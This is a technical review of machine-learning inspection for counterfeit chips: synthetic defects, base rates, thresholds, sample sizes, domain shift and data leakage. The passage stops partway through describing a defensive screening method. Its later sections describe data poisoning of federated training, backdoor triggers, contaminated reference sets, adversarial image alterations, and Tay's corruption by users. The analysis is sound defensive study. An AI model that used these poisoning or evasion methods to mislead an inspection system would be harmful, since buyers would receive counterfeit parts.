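Wear on genuine chips causes the opposite error. If every scratched image in the training set is labeled "counterfeit" and every clean one "authentic", training favors treating scratches as proof of counterfeiting. The network will then tend to flag genuine chips that rubbed against each other in a tray and to pass clean clones. Adding more scratch overlays with the same label would strengthen this association.

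### Evidence from other industries

Factories have the same shortage of defective examples, and several recent factory studies trained models on synthetic defects and tested them on real ones. The results are better than the chip studies alone would suggest, particularly when real examples are very scarce.

*Accelerating New Product Introduction for Visual Quality Inspection* (Güğül, Levi and Acar, 2026) describes a diffusion model that learned from four real scratches on a grey metal product and drew 150 new ones on photographs of undamaged surfaces. A detector trained on only the four real scratches reached a mean average precision of 78.8% on 129 other real scratches. This score combines how many defects a detector finds with how many of its reports are correct. Adding the synthetic scratches to the training data raised it to 83.3%.

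In a second experiment, Güğül and colleagues had no scratches from the new product, only from an older one with a white surface. A detector trained on the older product scored 65.0% on the new one. After further training on synthetic scratches drawn on the new surface, it scored 85.1%. This is strong evidence that synthetic defects can help a model adapt to an unfamiliar surface. However, the researchers work for Relimetrics, which sells inspection software, and their data are private. They also accepted a very loose match between the reported and actual positions of a scratch when scoring. At the software's normal threshold, the best detector still missed about a third of the real scratches.

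Krassnig and Gruber provide the clearest measurements of how much a few real examples help. Their program draws each defect along a random path, gives it a texture, and rejects it if it is too faint to see. A network trained only on these drawings found 73 of 95 real defects (76.8%) under the first kind of lighting and raised 11 false alarms on 1,470 defect-free samples. With ten real defects added to the training set, it found 84.2% and raised one false alarm, and with 172 added it found 95.8%. In four of the five network designs they tried, training on drawn defects alone worked better than training on ten real defects alone, which is a good reason to start with drawings.

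Under a second kind of lighting, the drawings worked less well, and the network found only 62.2% of the real defects. Of its 28 misses, 23 were defects spread over a large area, such as misaligned patterns, which the program could draw only poorly or not at all. Adding nine real defects of mixed kinds raised the share found to 93.2%. Nine large-area defects raised it to 91.9%, but nine small, point-like defects raised it only to 66.2%, so a few real examples helped most when they showed what the drawings could not. Krassnig and Gruber chose their thresholds on the test set, so all these figures may be somewhat high, but that can't explain such a large contrast.

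Synthetic images add less when real defects are plentiful. In *SynSur*, Kühn, Pommeranz and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion model to generate images of pits on machine spindles and scratches on phone screens. For the pits, a detector reached an average precision of 0.652 when trained on real images, 0.393 when trained on synthetic ones, and 0.667 when trained on both. Combining the two did not improve a second detector's average precision. For the scratches, real images alone gave 0.953 and synthetic images alone gave 0.500, and no mixture did better than real images alone.

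Rendered scratches show a similar pattern. In an experiment with a glossy toy car, summarised by Sinha and colleagues, a detector trained on half of the real images plus rendered ones did better than one trained on all the real images. A detector trained only on rendered images did clearly worse. In electronics, Siemens and Nvidia plan to generate images of good and defective circuit boards so that a factory can prepare its inspection system before it builds the first board. Their announcement, as reported in Evertiq's *Siemens partners with Nvidia to advance AI-powered PCB inspection* (2026), gives no accuracy figures.

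### When the sound items are worn too

Unlike most of these products, genuine chips may be worn. The closest comparison is *Effectiveness of Synthetic Defects for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Small Load Carriers* (Wahyudi, Paxton and colleagues, 2026), which studies the reusable boxes that hold parts in factories. The boxes get scuffed and discoloured in normal use, and an inspector has to decide which ones are defective. The study used 1,929 images of acceptable boxes and 1,156 of defective ones.

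One study measured how often a classifier rates a random defective box as more likely to be defective than a random acceptable one, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. A classifier trained on real acceptable boxes and drawn defects scored between 0.47 and 0.70, depending on the drawing method. Adding 10% of the real defects raised the score to 0.88. On a standard set of surface textures, photographed under controlled conditions, the same type of classifier scored 0.995 with drawn defects and 0.994 with 10% of the real ones. A developer who had tested only on the textures would have concluded that real defects were unnecessary.

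To find the reason, Wahyudi and colleagues compared the average directions in which real and drawn defects move an image's embedding. An angle of 0 degrees between them would mean that both move it in the same direction, and 90 degrees that the changes are unrelated. The angle was 42 degrees for the textures and 73 degrees for the boxes. The average directions for two halves of the real box defects differed by only 23 degrees. Even when they matched the drawn defects to the size of real ones and placed them mainly on the box, the drawn defects did not come close to real ones.

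The same kind of drawing worked much better when Wahyudi and colleagues used it with three anomaly detectors that learn from acceptable boxes and use drawn defects only as examples of departures from normal. The detectors scored 0.87 to 0.90 without any real defects. For this purpose, a drawn defect apparently only has to differ from an acceptable surface, not resemble a particular kind of damage. This favours using drawn scratches to train the reference-based methods described earlier, rather than labelling them "counterfeit". The comparison still needs repeating on chips, where a genuine part may have an unusual surface and a counterfeit may look entirely normal.

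The factory results also suggest that even a few confirmed counterfeits would be worth adding to a training set. Mehraban and colleagues measured eight fake amplifiers, nearly as many as the nine real defects that made such a difference in screen printing. The amplifiers would probably help less, because the printing defects all came from one product at one production site, while counterfeit chips come from many sources. A laboratory would also need other confirmed fakes for testing.

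## What reported accuracy means for a buyer

Researchers often test a classifier on roughly equal numbers of counterfeit and genuine chips, because a few counterfeits are too few to estimate the miss rate well. A buyer's deliveries normally contain far more genuine chips. This may leave the miss rate and false alarm rate unchanged, but it can greatly lower precision, the share of flagged chips that are counterfeit, so that inspectors spend more of their time on good parts.

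### When counterfeits are rare

Lodge and colleagues report an accuracy of 94.17%, a precision of 93.25% and a recall of 95.11%. Recall is the share of counterfeits that a model catches, so their miss rate is just under 5%. The false alarm rate follows from the other numbers. Their test set has about 450 images labelled counterfeit and 508 labelled authentic. A recall of 95.11% means that the model caught 428 of the 450. If those 428 make up 93.25% of everything it flagged, it flagged 459 images, and 31 of them were authentic. That is 31 false alarms in 508, or about 6.1%. (These counts imply an accuracy of 94.47%, slightly above the reported figure, but the difference is too small to matter to a buyer.)

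Suppose a distributor runs the model on 100,000 parts, 100 of them counterfeit. With the same error rates, the model catches about 95 counterfeits and misses five. It also flags 6.1% of the 99,900 genuine parts, which is about 6,100 false alarms. Only about 95 of the roughly 6,200 flagged parts are counterfeit, so precision falls from 93% to about 1.5%.

Accuracy is still about 94%, so it does not reflect this problem. A program that passed every part without inspecting it would be 99.9% accurate on the same delivery. The table repeats the calculation for other base rates.

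| Counterfeits per 100,000 parts | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 5,500 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 6,000 | 14% |
| 100 | 95 | 6,100 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 9 or 10 | 6,100 | 0.2% |

Even a precision of 1.5% has some value. At one minute per part, an inspector would need about 103 hours to examine the flagged parts, compared with 1,667 hours for the whole delivery. But an inspector who finds 64 good parts for every fake may start to dismiss the flags. The calculation is also optimistic, because the model's "counterfeits" were photographs with drawn-on wear, and nobody has measured how many real counterfeits it misses.

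Which row of the table applies depends on where the buyer gets its chips. *Method to Mitigate Electronic Component Shortages and Validate Secondary Market Unauthorized Components*, a 2021 Cybord and Siemens talk by Weiss and Yadin, puts the share of problem parts at 0.5 to 2% from trusted sources and 5 to 10% on the open market. These are a vendor's estimates, and they include old, badly handled and defective parts as well as counterfeits. Weiss has elsewhere given a far lower figure for defective items, often fewer than one in 10,000 components, so a buyer would do better to count the confirmed counterfeits in its own records, separately for each type of supplier.

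The base rate also determines what a buyer can conclude from Cybord's claimed accuracy of more than 99.5%. If 5% of parts were bad, software with that accuracy would make fewer than 500 errors in 100,000 parts, so it would have to catch more than 90% of the 5,000 bad ones. If only 0.1% were bad, software could reach the same accuracy without catching any of them.

Counterfeits often arrive by the reel, so a buyer can compare the number of chips flagged on a reel with the number expected if all were genuine. With the error rates above, a reel of 2,000 genuine chips would produce about 122 flags and a reel of 2,000 counterfeits about 1,900. A reel that was one-tenth counterfeit would produce about 300, still clearly more than a genuine reel. At 1% counterfeit, the expected count is 140, which is hard to tell from 122 because chance can easily move the count by 20. The comparison also assumes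 that errors are independent. A change in the manufacturer's moulding compound, for example, may cause the model to flag most of a genuine reel.

### Choosing the threshold

A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but more misses. Many papers report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the measure used in the study of factory boxes, instead of results at a single threshold. AUROC covers all possible thresholds, including many that no buyer would use. Lodge and colleagues report an AUROC of 98.3%, compared with 50% for guessing.

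Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues, researchers at Intel and the car-parts maker Valeo, used a more practical measure in *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025). They set the threshold so that a detector missed 2% of defective parts, then measured the share of sound parts it passed. One detector, PatchCore, compares small areas of an image with stored examples from normal images. On a collection of pharmaceutical pills, it had an AUROC of 93.2% and passed 45.0% of the sound items. On a set of 12 industrial products, its AUROC was lower, at 86.5%, but it passed more of the sound items, 49.6%.

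The result was much worse on VAD, a collection of images of one product with more than 20 kinds of real defect. PatchCore had an AUROC of 88.0%, but with misses held to 2%, it passed only 16.5% of the sound parts. Inspectors would have had to recheck the other 83.5%.

The best threshold depends on what each error costs. If checking a false alarm costs $5 and a missed counterfeit costs $5,000 in repairs, then with the error rates of Lodge and colleagues, false alarms in the delivery with 100 counterfeits would cost about $30,000 and misses about $25,000. A stricter threshold might cut false alarms to 0.1% of genuine parts but miss half the counterfeits. False alarms would then cost $500, but misses would cost $250,000. If a missed counterfeit cost $100, as it might in a cheap toy, the stricter threshold would be cheaper overall, at $5,500 instead of about $31,000.

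A buyer can only make this calculation if the developer reports both error rates at several thresholds. Neither accuracy at a single threshold nor AUROC is enough.

### What a small test can show

In their infrared study, Ghosh and colleagues classified all 25 chips correctly with the best of three settings. A perfect score on 25 chips would be weak evidence even if they had tested only one setting. A system with a true error rate of 11.3% would still have a 5% chance of getting 25 independent chips right, because 0.887²⁵ is about 0.05. Such a score would therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above about 11%.

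Only the 15 defective chips count toward the miss rate. Correctly identifying all 15 is compatible with a miss rate of up to 18%. The chips are also not really independent, since they came from just two part types and chips of one type may share the same fault.

The same formula gives the number of chips needed for a stronger claim, if the system makes no errors at all:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Chips needed, with no errors |
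|---|---|
| Error rate below 10% | 29 |
| Error rate below 5% | 59 |
| Error rate below 1% | 299 |
| Error rate below 0.1% | 2,995 |

A laboratory can measure false alarms with the sample size in the last row, because it can buy 3,000 genuine chips from an authorised distributor. Measuring misses requires confirmed counterfeits, and even the 299 in the row above would be hard to find. A buyer should therefore expect a well-run trial to measure the false alarm rate precisely and the miss rate much more roughly.

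Results from larger tests can be unreliable for other reasons. Fushshilat and colleagues reported 98.11% accuracy in sorting used chips, based on 211 test images. Allowing for sampling error alone, the true figure would be between roughly 95% and 99.5%. But the same type of network scored 90% and 93% when they divided the same photographs differently between training, validation and testing. They attribute the differences mainly to the size of the validation set, the images used to decide when to stop training. They trained each version only once, so random variation between runs could also explain the differences. The reported 98.11% is the best of several results, and a buyer who repeated the work should expect a lower figure.

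Lodge and colleagues tested on far more images, and the sampling error in their recall is only about two percentage points. They leave repeated runs with different random starting points to future work.

### When the photographs change

Reported accuracy describes performance on the images used in the trial. The buyer may have a different camera, an older lamp or dirtier parts, and this difference, called domain shift, can lower accuracy considerably. Weiss's board-inspection preprint, *Secure Hardware Assurance Using Visual AI and Deep Learning on AOI Imaging* (2025), includes one of the few measurements of this effect on electronics. The first step of its inspection finds components and identifies their package type. The F1 score for this step, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, was 0.96 on clean production boards, 0.92 on cleaned scrap boards and 0.82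 on scrap boards with oxidation and damage.

If precision and recall were equal, the network would have missed 4% of the components on clean boards and 18% on the degraded ones. The training images included scrap boards of both kinds, so its training covered similar dirt and damage. A network trained only on clean boards might have done worse.

Weiss claims under 0.5% false positives and under 1% false negatives for the complete system. These are the vendor's own figures, and it does not state how many anomalies they are based on. Even if they held for counterfeits, the delivery with 100 counterfeits would produce up to 500 false alarms, about five for every counterfeit detected.

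Changing the file format can also reduce accuracy. Fushshilat and colleagues report that compressing their images lowered accuracy by 8 to 9 points, but a loss that large appears in only one of their three comparisons, where accuracy fell from 98% to 89%. In the other two, it fell from 90% to 89% and from 93% to 91%. The lookalike logic chips were affected most, with F1 scores falling by 10 to 15 points, while chips with a distinctive shape lost less than 3. This is a bad sign for detecting remarked parts, where the evidence may be in the fine detail of the lettering. A buyer should at least save images in the same format as the developer did.

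Researchers in industrial inspection have studied domain shift more thoroughly. Their older test collections have become too easy: some detectors score above 99.9% AUROC on MVTec AD, a popular set of photographs of manufactured objects and materials. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor with eight inspection tasks, very small defects and changes of lighting. Leading methods averaged below 60% on a standard measure of how well they locate defects. On this type of measure, the detector PatchCore scored 92.7% on the old collection and 53.8% on the new one. *SPARC* (2026), which proposes a way to recalibrate detectors after such shifts, notes that the products and defects also differ, so lighting explains only part of the gap.

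A competition on the new collection isolated the effect of lighting more cleanly. Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Reality*, compared results on the same scenes under the training light and under a mixture of familiar and new lights. The score was an F1 for outlining the defective pixels, which is harder than just accepting or rejecting a part:

| Detector | Training light | Mixed lights |
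|---|---|---|
| ISVL, the winning entry | 53.8% | 51.4% |
| MSFlow, an existing method | 21.8% | 9.0% |
| EfficientAD, an existing method | 15.4% | 8.0% |
| PatchCore | 3.7% | 3.4% |

The winner's score fell only slightly, which is encouraging, and the organisers credit much of the entrants' progress to training on images with varied lighting. PatchCore's score also fell only slightly, but it was close to zero from the start. *Robust AD* (Pemula, Zhang and Dabeer, 2025) proposes measuring robustness by the relative drop in performance when conditions change. The table gives good reason to report the original score alongside that drop.

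Detectors that score about equally well in one test can score very differently when the photographing conditions change, so a buyer may not be able to predict the later scores from the original ones. Baitieva and colleagues tested PatchCore and a newer method, GLASS, on photographs of aircraft-engine blades. Under the original conditions, PatchCore had an AUROC of 71.9% and GLASS 72.7%. After real changes of background, light and camera angle, PatchCore scored 70.3% and GLASS 55.6%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

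Methods that compare a part with genuine references may be especially vulnerable, because a new lamp can make every genuine part look unusual. Efe and Temizel (2026), in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, used software to darken some test images and zoom out on others. Detectors that compare images with normal ones lost 9.7 to 34.1 points of AUROC, and one of the best fell from 97.7% to 68.1%. Many altered images of defect-free products scored as more abnormal than a typical unaltered image of a defective one.

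Efe and Temizel also trained a classifier on normal images and synthetic anomalies, so it did not need to compare each test image with a normal one. Its score fell only from 93.2% to 92.5%, even when its training had not included darkened or zoomed-out images. The anomalies in this experiment were missing or wrongly combined parts, which remain easy to see in a darker picture. The visibility of scratches and sanding marks depends much more on the light, so the advantage may not carry over to chips.

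### How a test can be too easy

Developers usually divide their images at random, which can put nearly identical pictures in both the training set and the test set. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026) measured this overlap in its collection of images of data-centre hardware. It reduced each image to a 64-bit fingerprint and grouped images whose fingerprints differed from that of a central image by at most six bits. After a random split, 75% of the test images had a near-duplicate in the training set. Keeping each group entirely within one set reduced this share to zero.

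*Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) reports such overlap in most image collections, and its experiments show that models memorise both exact copies and nearly identical pictures. Fushshilat and colleagues photographed chips at several angles and positions. They say they divided the pictures in proportion to the number of each type, but do not say whether they kept all the pictures of one chip together. If the same chip appeared in both the training and test sets, the network could have recognised its particular scratches instead of its type.

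For counterfeits, it is not enough to put different chips in the training and test sets. Chips from one fake reel probably share the same sanding, ink and lettering, so a model trained on half the reel gets an easy test on the other half. It is safer to keep each reel, and preferably everything from one supplier, entirely in either the training set or the test set. Developers can then withhold each source from training in turn and measure how well the model detects counterfeits from that source.

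The number of part types in a test also matters, because a distributor may handle thousands of them. According to *Real-IAD Variety* (2025), detectors that use one model for many products lost 10 to 20% of their performance when the number of product types grew from 30 to 160. Performance stayed steady for models designed to work with few or no examples of each product. A test on a handful of familiar chip types could therefore greatly overstate the accuracy a general distributor would get, though the loss may be larger or smaller for chips.

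A network can also learn to identify counterfeits from differences in the camera or background, as may have happened with the second camera in the infrared study. Developers can test for such clues by covering the chip in every image and training the same network on what remains. If it still separates genuine from counterfeit better than chance, the background contains clues to the label. This test can't detect differences in sharpness or colour on the chip itself, so it is still important to photograph genuine and counterfeit chips in the same sessions.

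Finally, developers can make a test too easy by using it to adjust their model. Baitieva and colleagues found that researchers often stop training at the point where the test score is highest. To show how much the stopping point matters, they chose it with separate validation images, and one detector's AUROC on VAD rose from 68.4% to 82.5%. This was legitimate, but choosing the stopping point with the test images would mix real improvement with luck. In the lighting competition, the organisers kept the test labels secret, allowed each account two submissions a week, and required entrants to fix their thresholds in advance. Counterfeit detection has no comparable public test.

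### What a convincing trial would report

A convincing trial would need several thousand genuine chips from authorised sources, covering many part types and lots, some with ordinary handling marks. It would also need a few hundred counterfeits confirmed by evidence other than their appearance. If the system missed 15 of 300 counterfeits, the miss rate would be 5%, with a plausible range of about 3 to 8%. The trial's report should state how many reels and suppliers the counterfeits came from, because 300 chips from three reels are closer to three independent examples than to 300.

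The developer should fix the model and the threshold before seeing the test images, and should keep the tested reels and some part types out of training. The most useful results would be plain counts of misses and false alarms for each type of counterfeit, because an average could hide a system that catches every sanded chip but misses every clean clone. The developer should also repeat the test with a second camera and lamp at the same threshold, and report those results.

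Precision should be measured on a realistic mix of genuine and counterfeit parts, or at least recalculated for the share of counterfeits in the buyer's own deliveries. Krassnig and Gruber deliberately made their factory test sets unbalanced to resemble real inspection. A chip trial could do the same by adding a few known counterfeits to a long run of ordinary deliveries. The developer should count the parts the system could not judge, such as those with blurred images, because leaving them out would make both error rates look better.

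A buyer can run a small version of this trial before signing a contract for a commercial system. The buyer would mix 59 confirmed counterfeits from different sources into a batch of genuine chips, keep a private list of the counterfeits' serial numbers, and have the vendor inspect the batch. If the system caught all 59, the buyer could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of similar counterfeits. The buyer could also estimate the extra inspection work from the number of genuine chips the system flagged.

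## How false or altered data can mislead an inspection model

An ordinary accuracy test measures the errors a system makes when nobody is trying to mislead it. But some people would profit from misleading a counterfeit detector, and they may supply its training pictures, its reference parts or the chips it inspects. Accidents can do similar damage, for example when someone mistakenly labels a picture of a convincing fake as genuine in the training set.

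### What an attacker might control

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the current edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It classifies attacks by when they happen and by what the attacker wants, controls and knows. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or changes training examples. An evasion attack leaves the model unchanged and alters its input, and the altered input is called an adversarial example.

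An attacker may want to make a model useless for everyone, cause particular wrong answers, or extract private information. A counterfeiter would mainly want particular wrong answers, so that fakes pass as genuine.

Reference parts deserve separate treatment in chip inspection because inspectors get them differently from training images and usually have far fewer of them. NIST has no separate category for reference parts, and corrupted ones would presumably count as poisoned training data.

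| What the attacker controls | NIST's term | Where researchers have shown an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Training images or their labels | Data poisoning | Chip images, in one simulated experiment |
| Parts or images accepted as references | Data poisoning | Steel and other factory products, with simulated accidents |
| The part shown to the finished system, or its image | Evasion | Factory products and chip layouts, but apparently not package photographs |

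### Training one model across several companies

The experiment on chip images uses federated learning, in which each organisation keeps its own images. A central server sends the current model to the participants, known as clients. Each client trains the model on its own images and sends back an update containing the changed weights. The server combines the updates into a new shared model and sends it out to start the next round.

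Federated learning lets chip companies train a model together without sharing their images. Lee, Bowman and colleagues explain in *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* that a single organisation struggles to collect enough images, but sharing them could expose valuable designs. They tested the method on synthetic electron-microscope images of circuits, using a network to separate circuit features from background. They scored the network by how much its outlines overlapped with the correct ones.

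A network trained on one client's 10 images reached an overlap of 93.5%. Federated learning across nine such clients reached 95.5%, and a network trained on all 90 images in one place reached 95.7%. Federated learning therefore achieved about nine-tenths of the gain from pooling the images. The test was favourable because all the images came from the same generator with the same settings, whereas real companies use different cameras, store their data in different formats and handle different parts.

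They may also worry that the updates will expose their images. In simulations, Lee and colleagues partly reconstructed circuit images from the updates of clients that had each trained on a single image. *A Data-Free Membership Inference Attack on Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance*, by Lee, Bowman and colleagues, considers attacks that reveal whether particular data were used in training.

The usual way to combine updates is weighted averaging, in which each client's update counts in proportion to its share of the data. Suppose three test laboratories have 1,000, 600 and 400 images, and their training changes one weight in the model by +0.10, +0.20 and −0.05. The server calculates

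0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.2 × (−0.05) = 0.10

and changes the shared weight by that amount. If the smallest laboratory sent +5 instead, through malice or a software fault, the average would jump to 1.11.

Two other rules are meant to limit the effect of such outliers. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values for each weight and averages the rest. Krum selects the one update closest to its neighbours.

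Both rules work best when honest participants send similar updates, which chip companies may not do. An honest laboratory that mostly inspects old ceramic packages could send unusual updates, and the rules might discard them. In *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*, a survey of more than 200 papers, Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025) warn that differences between clients' data weaken such defences. Vassilev and colleagues add that motivated attackers can get around rules meant to exclude malicious updates.

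### The poisoning experiment on chip images

Lodge and colleagues presented their experiment at the PAINE conference in 2025 and summarised it in their 2026 paper. Their hypothetical attacker is a member of the supply chain, such as a distributor or test laboratory, that joins the shared training and wants counterfeits to pass as genuine. It controls its own images and training but cannot see anyone else's data or interfere with the server.

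Lodge and colleagues divided the images unevenly among 50 simulated clients. Five of the clients were malicious and held 4.46% of the training data, or roughly 200 images. The researchers added faint artificial marks to all the malicious clients' images, both authentic and counterfeit, and compared the shared model's accuracy with and without the poisoned images. The last column below gives each drop in accuracy as a number of images, based on a test set of about 958.

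| Rule for combining updates | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, poisoned | Drop in points | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted averaging | 94.47% | 93.01% | 1.46 | 14 |
| Trimmed mean | 93.33% | 92.18% | 1.15 | 11 |
| Krum | 83.42% | 78.73% | 4.69 | 45 |

Lodge and colleagues conclude that the attack degrades the shared model under all three rules while remaining undetected. The evidence for the first two rules is weak. If the clean and poisoned models had been tested on separate sets of this size, chance alone could have produced a difference of up to about 2.2 points in either direction, and both drops are well within that range.

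The two models were probably tested on the same images, which would make the comparison more sensitive. The gain in sensitivity depends on how often the models disagreed. If the poisoned model made 14 new errors and the models otherwise agreed on every image, chance would be an unlikely explanation. If it made 39 new errors and corrected 25 old ones, the net loss would still be 14 images, but chance would be a plausible explanation. The 2026 paper doesn't give these counts.

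Training also adds randomness, because each run starts from different random weights and, in this experiment, the images were divided among clients at random. Only repeated runs could show whether poisoning lowers accuracy by more than this random variation, and the 2026 paper reports none for these comparisons. Accuracy dropped under all three rules, which is slight evidence of a real effect. If poisoning did nothing and the three comparisons were independent, accuracy would still drop in all three about one time in eight.

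Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop under Krum. But Krum keeps only one client's update in each round, so its results may vary more from run to run. Even without an attack, Krum's accuracy was 11 points below that of weighted averaging. Weighted averaging was much more accurate even with five malicious clients than Krum was with none, so a group of companies that adopted Krum as a precaution would have lost far more accuracy than they would have lost to the attack under weighted averaging.

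Overall accuracy also doesn't show how many more counterfeits passed as genuine, which matters most to a buyer, and the paper gives no miss rate under poisoning. About 450 of the test images carried the counterfeit label. If all 14 extra errors under weighted averaging were missed counterfeits, as the attacker in the scenario wants, the miss rate rose by about three percentage points. If they were all false alarms, no additional counterfeits got through and the inspectors only had more good parts to check.

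The results also don't show whether the attack created a backdoor. In NIST's taxonomy, a backdoor is a pattern that the attacker puts into some training examples and later into the inputs they want the model to misjudge. A model with a backdoor can work normally on everything else, so its accuracy on ordinary images may barely change. Lodge and colleagues call their marks a trigger, the usual word for such a pattern, but they don't report accuracy separately for test images that carry the marks.

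The marks on the poisoned images in the authentic class looked like scratches, so these images resembled unaltered photographs of genuine chips with handling marks. The "counterfeit" class already consisted of photographs with drawn-on wear. A distributor who contributed correctly labelled photographs of scratched genuine chips might therefore also lower the model's score on this test, while making it better at inspecting real deliveries.

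The scenario and the experiment don't match well. The paper mentions small deviations in etching, doping and metal layers as examples of what an attacker might change. These are features of the silicon, which a package photograph cannot show.

The experiment shows that a minority of clients can feed altered images into shared training and that none of the three rules is certain to keep them out. This justifies checking clients before training, as Lodge and colleagues propose with FedEDAuth. The experiment doesn't establish how much harm the altered images do.

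### Counterfeits among the references

A poisoned reference can mislead an inspection model even if nobody has access to the software. If SparkFun had kept one of its fake ATmega328 microcontrollers as the reference for that part, later fakes from the same source would have matched it, and genuine chips would have looked wrong.

In *When More References Hurt*, Kalantary and Khoramdel (2026) measured this risk using photographs of steel strip. Like PatchCore, their detector compares small patches of an image with stored patches from normal images. It scores each patch by its distance to the nearest stored one, so a single stored defect may be enough to make similar defects look normal.

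The experiment started with 51,200 patches from eight clean images, and some of these patches were then replaced with ones showing defects. The score in the table combines precision and recall over all thresholds, and higher is better.

| Share of stored patches that show defects | Score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1030 |
| 0.5% | 0.0759 |
| 5% | 0.0632 |
| 20% | 0.0587 |

The first 0.5%, or 256 patches, caused more than half of the total loss. The detector was weak even with clean references, so a better one might respond differently. The results also come from a single split of the data. The experiment imitated accidental contamination and did not test what a deliberate attacker could do.

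A further test more closely resembles a distributor's decision whether to accept more references without verifying them. On images not used to develop the method, two verified images gave an average score of 0.098. Adding eight unverified images lowered it slightly, to 0.092, while using only eight verified images raised it to 0.141. For chips, this suggests that a few trustworthy parts can be more useful than a larger collection of uncertain origin.

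Safarov, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Distilled Selection for Noise-Robust Anomaly Detection*, tested stronger detectors on several industrial image collections. One detector, Dinomaly, learns to reproduce the features of normal images and flags whatever it reproduces badly. On VisA, a set of industrial inspection images, its AUROC was 98.5% with clean training images. It fell to 97.4% when 2% of the supposedly normal training images showed defects, and to 93.6% when 10% did.

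The same defective images also appeared in the test set, which probably made the drop larger than it would have been with new defects. On Real-IAD, another industrial dataset with its own rules for adding defects, 10% contamination lowered Dinomaly's AUROC only from 92.4% to 91.4%. The products also differ, so the repeated images may not fully explain the larger drop.

The harsher VisA test may be more relevant to chips than it seems, because fakes from one source tend to look alike. If an inspector took a reference from a counterfeiter's reel, that counterfeiter's next reel would closely match what the system had learned to accept.

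References need to cover the normal variety of a product as well as be free of contamination. *What Memory Composition Does Not Tell Us About Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports that removing contaminated references improved results in all 12 of its comparisons, but that the cleanest set did not perform best. An inspector who rejected every unusual-looking reference might remove a few counterfeits along with the only examples of genuine chips from a second factory.

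No published experiment appears to have measured how counterfeit references affect chip inspection. Such an experiment would be fairly easy, because a laboratory with a few confirmed fakes could add them one at a time to a set of genuine references and count how many other fakes began to pass.

### Altered images and altered parts

An attacker who cannot access the training images or references may still control the images given to the finished system. A network's score depends on thousands of pixels, so many changes too small for a person to notice can together change the result.

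Khan and Krawczyk (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, showed that small digital alterations to photographs can mislead detectors that compare factory products with a few normal images. Defective products scored as more abnormal than sound ones on unaltered photographs, but as less abnormal after the alterations. *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports the same weakness in other industrial detectors, and also shows that training on altered images makes a detector considerably more resistant.

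The result is severe, but Khan and Krawczyk assumed an attacker who knew everything about the detector and could change the digital image after the camera took it. Someone with that much access to a distributor's computers might find it simpler to change the recorded verdict.

The closest demonstration to chip inspection comes from chip design. *Are Adversarial Perturbations a Showstopper for ML-Based CAD?* (2019) tested a network that checks drawings of a chip's layout for hotspots, which are places likely to have manufacturing defects. Altered layouts caused the network to miss hotspots with a high success rate, even when the attacker could only submit layouts and see the network's outputs. A designer can change a digital layout file exactly, whereas a package photograph depends on the lamp, the lens and the position of the chip.

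A counterfeiter normally controls only the chip, so any change meant to mislead the model would have to be physical and still work under the buyer's lighting, magnification and cropping. Vassilev and colleagues describe how researchers used stickers to make a vision system misread road signs, and printed glasses frames to mislead face recognition. There seems to be no published test of such changes on chip packages, so nobody knows how well they would work.

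Ordinary counterfeiting is probably a greater danger than adversarial examples for now. Copying the lettering more carefully takes no knowledge of the buyer's software and works against every buyer at once. The result is not an adversarial example in the usual sense, because it would fool a person as well. Attackers in other fields also seem to prefer simple methods. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The study found 100 adversarial examples among them, whose makers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring.

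### Incidents outside the laboratory

None of NIST's examples of real attacks involves chip inspection, and Lodge and colleagues motivate their work with a hypothetical scenario.

The documented poisoning cases involve other kinds of software. People sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and somebody submitted variants of a ransomware family to the virus-checking service VirusTotal so that it would misclassify that family. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after users corrupted it in less than a day. All three systems kept learning from new material that outsiders supplied. A chip inspection system that retrained itself on each delivery would have a similar weakness, particularly if it treated every part it passed as a new example of a genuine part.

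Evasion has a longer public record. The identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition in the second half of 2020, some with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. A successful attempt could give immediate access to unemployment benefits.

The lack of a public case of data poisoning in chip inspection is only weak evidence that nobody has tried it. Companies tend to keep counterfeit incidents quiet, and a deliberately mislabelled image looks the same as an honest mistake. If a fake passed inspection and later failed in a product, investigators would probably look at the supplier first and might never examine the classifier's training images.

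## Protecting the training set and checking the verdict

Companies that train a shared model can screen each other's images before training starts. Lodge and colleagues built a method for this, FedEDAuth (Federated Embedding Distribution Authentication), and tested it on chip images. It controls which clients may train, whereas Krum and the trimmed mean act on model updates after the clients have trained. A buyer can also check a finished model's verdicts with evidence that doesn't come from a photograph.

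### How FedEDAuth screens a client

FedEDAuth adds a second server, the authentication server, which an independent body such as a standards organisation would run. This server holds trusted reference images and sends every client the same vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and relates each patch to all the others. The clients do not train this network, so a given image produces the same embedding for every client. Lodge and colleagues preferred a transformer to a convolutional network because a faint scratch can run across the whole package, but they report no comparison of the two.

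Each client runs its images through the transformer and sends the embeddings and labels to the authentication server. The images stay with the client. Lodge and colleagues say that the embeddings reveal very little about the images, though they did not test whether someone could reconstruct the images from them.

For each class, authentic and counterfeit, the server has already calculated the average reference embedding, the spread around it, and a distance threshold that nearly all reference embeddings (99%, for example) fall within. It then calculates three measures for every client:

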